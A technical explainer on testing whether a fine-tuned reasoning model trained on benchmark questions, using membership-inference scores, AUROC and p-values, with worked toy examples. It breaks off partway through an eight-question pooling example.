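# Testing whether a fine-tuned reasoning model was trained on its evaluation questions: membership inference on whole question sets

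## What the test tries to establish, and why one question is not enough

Membership inference is the attempt to determine from a machine learning model's outputs whether a particular text was in its training data. Privacy researchers devised it to measure how much a model reveals about that data. For language models, it is also used to detect contamination, which is the presence of evaluation questions, with or without their answers, in the training data. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, becomes much less useful once a model has trained on it, because a high score may then reflect memorized answers.

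A developer may fine-tune a small model on questions with worked solutions and then report a high score on a benchmark of similar questions. An outsider who wants to know whether the benchmark was in the training data can download the model and run any text through it, but the developer keeps the data private. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) studied a model of this kind, a version of Microsoft's small language model Phi-2 that an earlier project had fine-tuned on several question-answering datasets to write out its reasoning before answering.

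The written reasoning is called a chain of thought (CoT). The training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer takes a model already trained on a large general corpus and trains it further to reproduce given responses, here the worked solutions. A question in that training data is a member, and one outside it is a non-member. The outsider normally has only the questions and final answers, because developers do not release the chains of thought they train on (*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, 2025).

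Training on a text can leave a trace because it raises the probabilities that a language model gives to each successive token (a word or a piece of one) in that text. An auditor turns these probabilities into a single number for each text, the membership score, and compares it with a threshold. But texts differ greatly in how predictable they are even before a model trains on them. A model gives high probabilities to a plainly worded sum about apples that it never trained on, while an odd question with awkward numbers may stay improbable even after training. For a single question, the auditor can seldom separate the effect of training from the question's own predictability.

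### Four claims under one name

An accusation of contamination can mean at least four different things:

- this particular question was in the training data;
- some of the benchmark's questions were;
- all of them were;
- the model's benchmark score is higher than it would have been without them.

A question-level test assesses one question, while a dataset-level test pools the scores of many questions to test whether some of them were in the training data. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) defines α as the exposed fraction, the share of the benchmark that was in the training data, and tests the hypothesis α = 0 against α > 0. Rejecting α = 0 does not show whether α is 0.1 or 1, or which questions leaked. The paper's method for finding a lower bound on α needs a sample of known members as well as known non-members, which an outsider rarely has.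 Even with both, the lower bound was valid but too low to be useful at the sample sizes of a real audit.

A membership test does not measure score inflation, because a model may train on a question and still get it wrong, or train on one it would have answered correctly anyway. Other methods estimate inflation directly from performance. Exposure can also leave no trace in the model's outputs, and then no test that relies on those outputs can detect it, however many questions the auditor has.

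Even for a single question, membership in the training data is partly a matter of definition, because the model may have been trained on a lightly edited version. A strict definition that counts only exact copies can miss leaks that an auditor would care about. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) took texts from a model's training data and replaced one token in each with a random one. They then tested the altered texts using a threshold on loss, the average improbability of a text's tokens. The threshold was loose enough to flag 10 percent of ordinary non-members, but it flagged none of the altered texts.

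### AUROC, p-values and power in a small example

Suppose four members get membership scores of 9, 7, 6 and 4, and four non-members get 8, 5, 3 and 2, where higher means more member-like. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random member outscores a random non-member. The member scores higher in twelve of the sixteen possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Classifying each one as a member or non-member also requires a threshold. A threshold of 5.5 correctly identifies three of the four members but also flags the non-member that scored 8, which is a false-positive rate of one in four.

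All of this assumes we know which questions are members, but an auditor does not. In the auditor's version of the problem, the same eight scores come from a benchmark of four questions (9, 7, 6 and 4) and a reference set of four questions known to be unseen (8, 5, 3 and 2). The null hypothesis is that the benchmark was not in the training data. If that is true, and the two sets are otherwise alike, then every way of dividing the eight scores into two groups of four is equally likely. There are 70 ways, and in 12 of them the benchmark's total is at least as high as its actual total of 26. The p-value is 12/70, or about 0.17, so a clean benchmark would show a gap at least this large roughly one time in six.

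That evidence is too weak to justify accusing a developer. With forty questions on each side and the same spread of scores, the p-value drops below one in ten thousand, although the AUROC is still 0.75. A single question gives even weaker evidence than four. The question that scored 9 ranks above all four reference questions, but it would do so by chance one time in five, so its p-value is 0.2.

Such a number is not the probability that the benchmark is clean, and it is meaningful only if the reference questions are unseen and come from the same distribution as the benchmark. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) insist on this condition in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*. If the reference questions are harder than the benchmark questions, the difference in difficulty could produce the gap even if the model never trained on the benchmark.

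Power is the probability that a test detects contamination of a stated size when it is present. In the toy audit, with the customary cut-off of 0.05, only two of the 70 divisions are extreme enough to count, so the benchmark would have to win at least fifteen of the sixteen pairings. Leaked questions with an AUROC of 0.75 will usually fall short of that. If the audit would detect only 20 of every 100 such leaked benchmarks, its power is 0.2, and a p-value of 0.17 is little evidence that the benchmark is clean. Shihab and colleagues note that even a valid p-value does not show which exposed fractions the test could have detected.

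AUROC and p-values are easy to confuse when the test covers a whole set of questions. Puerto and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.79 for single questions from the fine-tuned Phi-2 and 0.99 for sets of twenty. They got the second figure by drawing 100 sets from a pool of questions whose membership they already knew and checking how well the pooled score ranked leaked sets above clean ones. That figure describes the method's average performance under controlled conditions. An auditor with one benchmark of unknown status cannot compute an AUROC for it, and an AUROC of 0.99 does not translate into a p-value of 0.01. Puerto's team adapted their method from *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024), which did report p-values and counted any below 0.1 as a detection. At that cut-off, a sound test still flags up to one clean dataset in ten.

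AUROC also doesn't determine the power of a pooled test. Two scores with similar AUROCs can differ in how well they detect a small fraction of exposed questions, and a score that barely separates individual questions can still give a clear signal when pooled over a large benchmark.

### How the early tests came to look better than they were

Most of the research has concerned pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge general corpus, and the early results were encouraging. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced a score called Min-K% Prob, built from the least probable tokens of a text, and a test set called WikiMIA. The members were 394 Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017, which the models had very likely trained on. The non-members were 394 articles from 2023 onwards, which the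 models could not have trained on. Min-K% Prob reached an average AUROC of 0.72.

However, the two groups also differed in age by at least six years. Duan and colleagues removed this difference by using the Pile, a public text collection randomly split into a training part and a held-out part, and the Pythia models, which had trained on the training part. Across five tests and models of up to 12 billion parameters, no AUROC exceeded 0.6 except on computer code from GitHub. When they changed only the comparison texts, using date-shifted Wikipedia articles as non-members, the AUROC of their best test on the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80.

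Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, made the same point using blind baselines, which are classifiers that see only the texts and not the model, so they cannot detect membership itself. On WikiMIA, at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the best published membership test caught 43.2 percent of the members. Checking whether the latest date mentioned in a text fell before 2023 caught 52.3 percent, and a simple classifier based on which words occur caught 94.7 percent. Blind baselines beat the best published result on all eight evaluation sets they examined. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, independently found that a word-count classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.99 on WikiMIA, with years such as 2014 and 2023 among its most useful words. They also ran a range of membership tests, including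 five recent ones whose inventors had reported improvements, on random splits of the Pile, and the AUROCs clustered around 0.5, which is chance level.

The tests may still have detected a little membership along with the dates. In a relevant experiment, Maini and colleagues replaced WikiMIA's older articles with Wikipedia text from the Pile's held-out part, on which the Pythia models had never trained. They kept the articles from 2023 onwards, so neither group contained any members. Min-K% Prob still separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.7, marking the older text as training data.

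Duan and colleagues give two main reasons why so little signal remains once the dates match. Pre-training passes over a very large corpus roughly once, so any one text has little effect on the model. Ordinary prose also repeats itself, so much of a "non-member" appears in fragments in the training data anyway. Better methods have helped only somewhat. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, scaled up one of the strongest known attacks, which requires training many additional models for comparison. The attack beat guessing on pre-trained models of up to a billion parameters, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

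*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent comparison. It used the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is entirely public, and matched members to non-members in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. A blind baseline then did no better than chance. The best of the 18 membership tests averaged an AUROC of 0.68.

### Why fine-tuning leaves a stronger trace

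An SFT dataset is much smaller than a pre-training corpus, so each example has more influence on the finished model. Developers usually train on it several times, and they do so late in training, so little later training can overwrite it unless reinforcement learning follows. Duan and colleagues found that AUROC rose steadily with the number of passes over the data, and that texts from the most recent training steps were noticeably easier to detect than earlier ones.

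The 2023 study that introduced WikiMIA also ran an experiment closer to the benchmark case. It mixed 200 examples from each of four evaluation datasets into 27 million tokens of general text and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the mixture for one pass. Min-K% Prob averaged an AUROC of 0.86 at distinguishing these examples from 200 others held back from each dataset, even though the two groups did not differ in date. The result depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model. Cutting the rate to a tenth lowered the AUROC on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 0.91 to 0.64.

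A larger training dataset can make the texts in it easier or harder to detect. In the same study, adding more general text around the evaluation questions made them easier to detect, apparently because they stood out more. News articles mixed with other news articles became harder to detect as the corpus grew, as theory predicts. An SFT dataset that contains only questions with solutions probably resembles the news case, since a leaked benchmark question looks much like the other questions.

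The OLMo-Detect results also suggest that the training stage is not the whole explanation. Conversations from OLMo 2's SFT data were about as hard to detect as ordinary web pages, with AUROCs near 0.6 even for the more effective tests. Purpose-made maths data was easier to detect. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, reached 0.88 when it appeared midway through training, and a version with chains of thought, used in the last stage, reached 0.90. Maths text from web pages and forums was not as easy to detect, and the number of copies in the training data did not explain the difference. These results are more encouraging for an auditor whose benchmark consists of maths problems with worked solutions than for one whose questions look like everyday chat.

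Even a fairly strong signal can't establish whether the model was trained on a particular question. With an AUROC of 0.79, and assuming for simplicity that the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of unseen questions catches only about 31 percent of the members. On a clean benchmark of 1,000 questions, it would flag about fifty, and the auditor could not tell whether any one of them had leaked or was just easy to predict. An upward shift in the average score of all 1,000, measured against a fair reference set, is much harder to explain by chance.

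## Choosing what text to score and how to score it

A dataset-level test pools membership scores from every question. To compute each score, the auditor chooses a text to run through the model and a formula that turns the resulting probabilities into a number. The choice of text usually matters more. In *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 800 questions with worked solutions, then tried to distinguish these from 200 questions held back at random. Using the average improbability of the tokens as the score, they got an AUROC of 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, from the questions alone and 0.97 from the same questions together with their solutions.

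### Which text to score

Each SFT example for a reasoning model consists of a question, a chain of thought and a final answer. A benchmark normally supplies the question and a reference answer, and the auditor can always have the model generate its own response.

The auditor already has everything needed to score the question alone. This score shows whether the model gives the question's exact wording a higher probability than the wording of comparable unseen questions. Whether training on the question raises that probability depends on how the developer set up the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

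Scoring the reference answer along with the question adds text that the developer very likely trained on. But a final answer is often a single number or letter, so it adds few tokens. In the training data, the answer also came after a long chain of thought, and training raised its probability given the question and that chain. The model never trained on the answer placed directly after the question. A model that is good at the subject will give correct answers a high probability whether or not it trained on them, so this score mixes membership with ability. Reference answers are more useful when the benchmark publishes complete worked solutions and the developer trained on those solutions unchanged.

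Scoring the question together with the chain of thought (CoT) used in training gives by far the strongest signal, but an outsider seldom has that CoT. Developers of small reasoning models often take their CoTs from a larger model, a practice known as reasoning distillation. They may sample several responses to each question, discard some and edit others, so asking the larger model the same question again would not reproduce the CoT used in training. But an auditor who suspects that the developer used a particular public set of solutions can score that set directly.

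Otherwise the auditor can let the model write the response. If SFT included the question, it trained the model to produce a particular solution, so the model may produce something similar with unusually high probabilities. This approach needs only the question, and it scores the kind of text that SFT trains the model to produce.

### What loss masking leaves in the question

Developers typically compute the SFT loss over the response tokens only, as Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) note in *WildTrace*. This is loss masking. For a question q and a response with tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

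loss = −[log p(y₁ | q) + log p(y₂ | q, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | q, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

Training makes the response more probable given the question, but the training loss has no term for the probability of the question itself.

Training on responses can still leave a weaker trace in the question's likelihood, because the model uses the same weights to predict every token. Much of this effect is general. Training on competition maths may raise the probabilities a model gives to all competition maths, including unseen questions, which does not help distinguish members from non-members. A more specific effect arises because chains of thought often begin by restating the problem. In one example from S1, a set of 1,000 questions with chains by Google's Gemini, the first sentence of the chain repeats most of the question. Training on that sentence teaches the model to predict the question's wording, although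 in a different position.

In experiments by Zhang, Choi and colleagues, the mean loss on the question gave an AUROC of 0.444 at their usual learning rate and 0.453 at a tenth of that rate, which was too low for the model to learn much. The shortfall from 0.5 therefore probably came from the random split, in which the members happened to be slightly less predictable. At ten times the usual rate, the AUROC rose to 0.546, and Min-K% Prob reached 0.572. So aggressive training left a trace in the questions themselves, which raised the AUROC by about 0.1. That is too little to classify single questions. A pooled test could use it, but at the usual rate there was no visible trace to pool.

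An auditor should therefore try to find out from the developer's published code or training recipe whether the training loss covered the question. If it did, the question was an ordinary training target, and scoring it alone is reasonable. If it did not, the AUROC of 0.79 that Puerto and colleagues obtained for single questions is a poor guide to how well the audit can perform.

### Scores for a text that the auditor supplies

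Most published scores start from the log-probabilities of a text's tokens. The auditor runs a text x of N tokens through the model and records ℓ₁ to ℓ_N, where ℓᵢ is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. These values are never positive, and a value near zero means the model assigned that token a probability near 1. If the text is a question with a solution, the auditor can keep only the values for the solution's tokens.

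| Score | Formula | Member-like when | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | L(x) = −(ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_N) / N | low | log-probability of each token |
| Zlib ratio | L(x) / Z(x) | low | the same |
| Lowercase ratio | L(x) / L(x in lower case) | low | the same, for two versions of the text |
| Min-K% | mean of the lowest K% of the ℓᵢ | high | the same as for mean loss |
| Min-K%++ | mean of the lowest K% of (ℓᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ | high | the model's whole prediction at each position |
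| Reference ratio | L(x) / L_ref(x) | low | log-probabilities from two models |

Perplexity is e raised to the power L(x), so it ranks texts in the same order as the mean loss. Z(x) is the size of the text in bits after compression with zlib, a standard compression program. A downloadable model provides everything in the table, but a commercial interface often returns no probabilities for supplied text, which rules out all six scores.

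The mean loss depends heavily on how predictable a text was before training, and the other scores are meant to correct for this. Repetitive text has a low loss but also compresses well, so dividing the loss by the compressed size removes some of the advantage. But L(x) is an average per token, while Z(x) grows with the length of the text, so longer questions tend to get lower ratios, which make them look more like training data. A comparison is therefore fair only if the benchmark and the reference set contain questions of similar length.

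The lowercase ratio compares a model's loss on a text with its loss on a lowercase copy. Training on the exact text should lower the loss on the original more than the loss on the copy. If a maths question has only two or three capital letters, the copy is almost identical, so the ratio carries little information. A related score, Neighbor, replaces some words with plausible alternatives and compares the original's loss with the average loss of the altered versions.

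These formulas vary between papers. *Can Watermarking Large Language Models Prevent Copyrighted Text Generation* (2024) credits the zlib, lowercase and reference ratios to 2021 work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, and defines them with the logarithm of perplexity, as in the table. *Ethicist* (2023) uses perplexity itself in the zlib and reference ratios. The two versions can rank the same questions differently, so an auditor has to choose one before looking at the results.

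Min-K% is based on the idea that an unseen text will probably contain a few tokens to which the model gives very low probabilities, while a text from the training data will contain fewer. Shi and colleagues tried values of K from 10 to 50 on a validation set and chose 20, so the score for a 40-token question depends on only its eight least likely tokens. They also found that detection improved as texts grew from 32 to 256 tokens, which suggests that the method may work less well on short questions, although their test articles differed in date as well as membership. The watermarking paper used the best of seven values of K in each experiment. An auditor cannot do that, because finding the best value requires knowing which texts are members.

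Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) objected in *Min-K%++* that Min-K% does not distinguish between two different causes of a low probability. Suppose that a model with a toy vocabulary of ten tokens gives the actual next token a probability of 0.2. If the remaining 0.8 is spread evenly over the other nine tokens, the actual token was the most probable one. If a single other token has all of the remaining 0.8, that token was four times as probable as the actual one.

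Min-K%++ separates them by comparing the token's log-probability with those of its alternatives. In the table, μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a token drawn at random from the model's own prediction at that position. The token in the first case scores +2, and the one in the second scores −2. The theoretical argument is that training tends to place its examples at local peaks of the model's distribution, so a training token should be likely relative to its alternatives even if its probability is low. Zhang, Sun and colleagues derived this for continuous data and applied it to tokens by analogy. The argument also assumes that the token was a training target, which the tokens of a masked question were not.

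The reference ratio uses a second model to estimate how predictable the text is in general. According to *Ethicist*, this can be a much smaller model trained on the same data or a model trained on different data. Shi and colleagues paired the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA with the 7-billion-parameter version. The method can't be used when no suitable second model is available, which *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes is the case for GPT-3.

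Auditors of fine-tuned models often have an advantage, because the model the developer started from may be public. Comparing a question's loss before and after fine-tuning cancels most of the effect of how predictable the question is. It also cancels any effect of the question having been in the pre-training data, so it tests only for contamination during fine-tuning.

### A worked example with ten tokens

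The log-probabilities below are invented values for the question "How many prime numbers lie between 20 and 40?", with each word, each number and the question mark treated as one token. The first column of numbers comes from a model that did not train on the question, and the second from the same model after fine-tuning on it without loss masking.

| Token | Not trained on it | Trained on it |
|---|---|---|
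| How | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| many | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| prime | −5.0 | −3.8 |
| numbers | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| lie | −3.0 | −2.4 |
| between | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 20 | −4.5 | −3.0 |
| and | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 40 | −2.6 | −1.6 |
| ? | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Sum | −19.0 | −14.5 |

The mean loss is 19.0/10 = 1.90 for the first model and 14.5/10 = 1.45 for the second, which correspond to perplexities of 6.7 and 4.3. Min-20% averages the lowest two of the ten values, which belong to "prime" and "20" in both columns. The score is (−5.0 − 4.5)/2 = −4.75 before training and (−3.8 − 3.0)/2 = −3.40 after.

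Training moved Min-20% by 1.35 but the mean loss by only 0.45, because most of the change fell on tokens that were hard to predict, while words like "and" were already nearly certain. The bigger shift isn't necessarily a clearer signal, because Min-20% uses only two tokens here and so will also vary more from one unseen question to the next.

The reference ratio is 1.45/1.90 = 0.76, so fine-tuning made this question more predictable. An auditor who has only the fine-tuned model can't calculate this ratio, because they have the 1.45 but not the 1.90.

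### How the scores perform on real models

The 7-billion-parameter model trained on S1 allows a direct comparison of the formulas. These are the AUROCs that Zhang, Choi and colleagues measured:

| Score | Question alone | Question with its training solution |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.444 | 0.972 |
| Zlib ratio | 0.474 | 0.940 |
| Lowercase ratio | 0.435 | 0.998 |
| Min-K% | 0.443 | 0.972 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.472 | 0.704 |

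No scoring formula made the audit work on the questions alone. When the scored text included the solutions, even the simple lowercase ratio identified 97 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, while the more sophisticated Min-K%++ did worst.

That model, however, had trained for five passes over only 800 examples. Zhang, Liu and Wei set aside 250 random examples from each of four tasks as non-members, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 2.15 million varied question-and-response pairs. Although they assumed that the auditor had the complete training examples, the mean loss reached an average AUROC of only 0.60 after this SFT stage, and Min-K%++, the best score here, reached 0.66. On maths the figures were 0.54 and 0.60. Using a reference model helped, but not enough for reliable detection. The best score on one model can therefore be the worst on another,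 and having the exact solution does not guarantee a strong signal when the training set is very large. An auditor can also combine several scores, as Puerto and colleagues did with ten.

### Scoring the tokens that the model generates

Zhang, Choi and colleagues designed a score of their own, Token Probability Deviation (TPD), for an auditor who has only the question. They had noticed that a distilled model, given a question from its training data, generates more tokens with probabilities close to 1. On unseen questions, more of the generated tokens have low probabilities. The method has five steps:

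1. Put the question to the model in its usual chat format and generate a response by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token every time.
2. Keep the first 300 tokens of the response, with the probability pᵢ that the model gave to each.
3. Compute how far each probability falls below a reference value τ: dᵢ = max(0, τ − pᵢ). The main experiments set τ to 1, so dᵢ is simply 1 − pᵢ.
4. Raise each dᵢ to the power 0.6, add up the results and divide by E, the number of tokens with a probability below τ.
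5. Compare the total with a threshold, and classify questions with low scores as members.

The formula is TPD(q) = (d₁^0.6 + … + d₃₀₀^0.6) / E. The exponent gives small deviations more weight. A token with a probability of 0.5 deviates from certainty fifty times as much as one with a probability of 0.99, but after step 4 it counts only about ten times as much. The auditor needs probabilities only for the generated tokens, not for any text written in advance.

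The main experiments used three public distillation sets. S1 has chains by Gemini, S1.1 has 1,000 examples with chains by DeepSeek-R1, and LIMO has 817 maths problems with chains from several models. In each case the researchers trained on a random 80 percent of the examples and drew their non-members from the rest, so the two groups came from the same distribution. TPD produced these AUROCs for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, with the share of members caught at a 1 percent false-positive rate in the last column:

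| Training set | 7B | 14B | 32B | Members caught, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.855 | 0.870 | 0.918 | 47.0% |
| LIMO | 0.694 | 0.671 | 0.728 | 33.5% |
| S1.1 | 0.617 | 0.562 | 0.649 | 11.0% |

The scores that used only the question's tokens had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57 on all nine models. Self-Critique, a score designed for models trained by reinforcement learning, did no better than chance. TPD reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 on Llama, Gemma and Mistral models trained on S1, even higher than on the Qwen models.

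The headline result is an AUROC of 0.918, with 47 percent of members caught at a 1 percent false-positive rate. This is impressive for an audit that needs only the question, but it is the best result among the Qwen models. The false-positive rate is also based on just two of about 200 unseen questions, so the true rate could be a few times higher. On S1.1, the same 32-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of only 0.649. The chains in S1.1 are about twice as long as those in S1 and come from a different teacher, but the experiments do not show which difference matters.

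Most of TPD's advantage comes from scoring only the beginning of the response. Averaging the probabilities of the first 1,000 generated tokens gave an AUROC of 0.847 for the 32-billion-parameter model on S1, and averaging only the first 300 gave 0.903. Measuring deviations from τ raised this to 0.920. Adding the exponent left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.918 but raised the share of members caught from 32 to 47 percent. The researchers explored these settings on the same model and dataset, so the 47 percent may be somewhat inflated. Tokens 700 to 1,000 hardly differed between members and non-members, probably because the opening of a response depends mainly on the question, while later tokens depend increasingly on what the model has already written.

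How well TPD works depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. On the 7-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.855 after five passes over S1, 0.753 after four and 0.579 after three. Raising the learning rate tenfold increased the AUROC to 0.956, and cutting the rate to a tenth left the AUROC at chance. Sampling at a temperature of 0.3, which lets some less probable tokens through, lowered the AUROC from 0.855 to 0.712. When the auditor tested a paraphrase of the training wording, the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.69, depending on model size.

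Larger training sets also appear to weaken the signal in generated tokens. The perplexity of the model's own response, a simpler relative of TPD, had an AUROC of 0.753 for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on S1. After training on 10,000 examples from OpenR1-Math-220k, a much larger public collection, its AUROC was 0.618 and TPD's was 0.665. On maths questions in the 2.15-million-example experiment by Zhang, Liu and Wei, the same perplexity score had an AUROC of 0.507. The experiments differ in more than size, so they can't isolate its effect, but they suggest that TPD works best for small distillation sets that the developer trained on repeatedly.

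Here too, an easy question can look like one the model was trained on, because the model gives its own tokens high probabilities in both cases. The random split kept the two groups about equally difficult, and an auditor's reference set also has to match the benchmark in difficulty.

### When the model returns only text

Some commercial models return no token probabilities but do show their reasoning, or a summary of it. Hu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Leaks Membership*, tested whether the wording of this reasoning can replace the missing probabilities. They gave each model a passage from a book or research paper and asked whether it had seen the passage before, where the passage came from and what the next word was. The reasoning tended to read like recall of a known source when the passage was familiar, and like a comparison of possible continuations when it was not.

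Counting words such as "hmm" and "wait" was unreliable, with AUROCs from 0.42 to 0.59 across four models. The main method, BlackSpectrum, instead converts the reasoning into a vector with a sentence encoder, a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. It then subtracts the part of this vector that points in the same direction as the passage's vector, to reduce the topic's influence.

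The method also needs two reference vectors. One is the average vector for reasoning about 50 proverbs that most models can complete from memory. The other is the average for reasoning about 50 artificial sentence openings that could continue in many ways. The membership score is the position of the new reasoning on the line between them, with 1 at the proverb end and 0 at the artificial-sentence end.

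Across QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini, scoring single passages gave an average AUROC of 0.69 for papers and 0.75 for books. Combining the passages of each document raised these to 0.89 and 0.94. On Claude Sonnet 4, the final answers without the reasoning gave only 0.52 and 0.57. The paper reports two different AUROCs for the reasoning on papers, 0.73 and 0.67, both well above the 0.52 for the answers. Condensing the reasoning into a short summary weakened the signal, which matters because only summaries are available from GPT-5 mini.

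These results have the same weakness as the early ones on WikiMIA. All the non-members were published after May 2025, while the members came from older test sets, so the reasoning may reflect a text's age or fame. In one of Claude's published traces, the reasoning is about the Mock Turtle from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which a model could recognize from the many quotations elsewhere. A random split between members and non-members would remove the problem, but outsiders don't have one for a closed model's training data.

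Hu and colleagues tested next-word prediction on passages of prose, not benchmark questions with worked solutions. On such questions, fluent reasoning without hesitation could simply mean that the problem was easy.

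## Pooling the scores into one verdict, and the experiment on a model trained on chains of thought

The chance effects of wording tend to cancel out over many questions, while the effect of training adds up. To use this, the auditor has to merge the several scores for each question into one number and then compare the whole question set with the reference set.

Maini and colleagues designed LLM Dataset Inference, a procedure for both steps, with copyright disputes in mind. In their running example, a novelist suspects that a developer trained a model on a published book. The novelist also has rejected drafts of the same chapters, which the developer cannot have seen. A trusted third party with access to the model's loss tests whether the model responds differently to the published chapters and the drafts. In a contamination audit, the benchmark replaces the book, and unseen questions of the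 same kind replace the drafts.

### LLM Dataset Inference step by step

1. Split the collection at random into two parts, A and B, and split the reference set in the same way.
2. Run both A parts through the model and compute many membership scores for every text. Maini and colleagues used 52. Besides perplexity, the zlib ratio and Min-K%, these included comparisons with four reference models and with altered copies of the text, for example with typos, synonyms or deleted words. Many of the 52 overlap.
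3. Put the scores on a common scale, and replace the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of each with its average.
4. Fit a linear regression to the A parts that predicts 0 for a text from the collection and 1 for a text from the reference set. This produces one weight for each score.
5. Apply the weights to the B parts, so that each text has a single number, and discard the highest and lowest 2.5 percent.
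6. Run a one-sided t-test on the B parts. A t-test compares the gap between two averages with the gap that random variation would normally produce. The null hypothesis is that the collection's average is at least as high as that of the reference set, and an average closer to 0 counts as evidence of training.

The split into A and B protects against false accusations. With 52 weights to adjust, a regression will always find some combination that separates the two A parts a little, even if the model was trained on neither, but a pattern that arose by chance in A should not recur in B.

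Learning the weights makes sense because no single score worked on every kind of text. On the Pile, the score based on replacing words with synonyms did well on philosophy papers but fell below an AUROC of 0.5 on medical abstracts. The regression relied on altered copies for one collection of web pages and on perplexity for another.

One random split can be lucky, so Maini and colleagues repeated the test with ten splits and combined the ten p-values:

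p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

The combined p-value is never smaller than the largest of the ten, which makes the rule cautious. Ten equal p-values would each have to be about 0.01 to bring it below the cut-off of 0.1. Ten p-values of 0.5, which are typical of a clean collection, combine to 0.999.

On the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, 1,000 texts were enough to detect training on all 20 sources in the Pile, often with p-values below 10⁻³⁰. More than half of the sources needed only about 100 texts. The signal was stronger in larger models and in models whose training data contained duplicates. To check for false positives, the researchers compared two halves of the held-out text for each source, and every p-value stayed above 0.1. If the p-values of clean collections were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about two of the 20 would have fallen below 0.1. The cautious combining rule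 probably explains part of why none did. The treatment of outliers also mattered, since some of the alternatives tested produced false positives.

The procedure is especially useful to an outsider because it needs no known members. The regression learns from the suspect collection itself. If the model never trained on that collection and the two sets are otherwise alike, the regression has no systematic difference between them to learn.

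The drawback is that the regression can give any score a positive or a negative weight. Suppose a clean benchmark is harder than its reference set. Its questions then have a higher loss, and the regression will use high loss as a sign that a text belongs to the benchmark. The same difference recurs in the B parts, so the t-test rejects the null hypothesis, even though training lowers loss. Although the test is one-sided, it responds to any consistent difference between the two sets. An auditor can guard against this by fixing the sign of each weight in advance, or at least by checking that the fitted weights have the expected signs.

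The procedure also needs the model's loss on supplied text. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) presents CatShift, a method that works without the loss, for models that return only text. CatShift fine-tunes the suspect model on one part of the collection and measures how much its outputs change on the rest. The outputs change more if the model had already trained on the collection. The auditor must therefore be allowed to fine-tune the model, which some commercial services offer for a fee.

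### A version that learns from known members

Puerto and colleagues adapted the procedure so they could measure its performance as an AUROC. They cut the 52 scores to ten: perplexity, the lowercase ratio, the zlib ratio and Min-K% for seven values of K between 5 and 60.

They also changed the linear map's training data to 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members. The map turns the ten scores into a number f between 0 and 1, where higher means more member-like. Known membership determines the direction of the weights, so the test no longer gives a positive result when the loss is too high. But the auditor now needs 1,000 questions that are certain to have been in the training data.

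For a collection of n questions, the method then computes one of two statistics:

t-score = (m − m_ref) / √(s² + s_ref²)

U-score = −(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of f in the collection, and m_ref and s_ref are those of the reference set. The auditor sorts the questions from both sets together, ranking the most member-like question 1, and r₁ to r_n are the ranks of the collection's questions. Because of the minus sign, a higher U-score is more member-like.

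The t-score differs from an ordinary t statistic because it leaves out the number of questions. With n questions in each set, the ordinary statistic is √n times as large. The omission doesn't affect the AUROC when all collections are the same size, because the AUROC depends only on how they rank. An auditor needs to include the sample size to compute a p-value.

### A worked example with eight questions

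In a small example, the collection and the reference set each contain four questions, and the linear map uses only two scores, the mean loss L and Min-20%. With invented weights, the map is f = 1.5 − 0.3 × L + 0.1 × Min-20%.

| Question | L | Min-20% | f | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection 1 | 1.0 | −4.0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Collection 2 | 1.5 | −3.5 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Collection 3 | 1.5 | −4.5 | 0.6 | 3 |
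| Collection 4 | 2.0 | −6.0 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Reference 1 | 2.0 | −4.0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Reference 2 | 1.5 | −6.5 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Reference 3 | 2.5 | −5.5 | 0.2 | 7 |
| Reference 4 | 2.5 | −6.5 | 0.1 | 8 |

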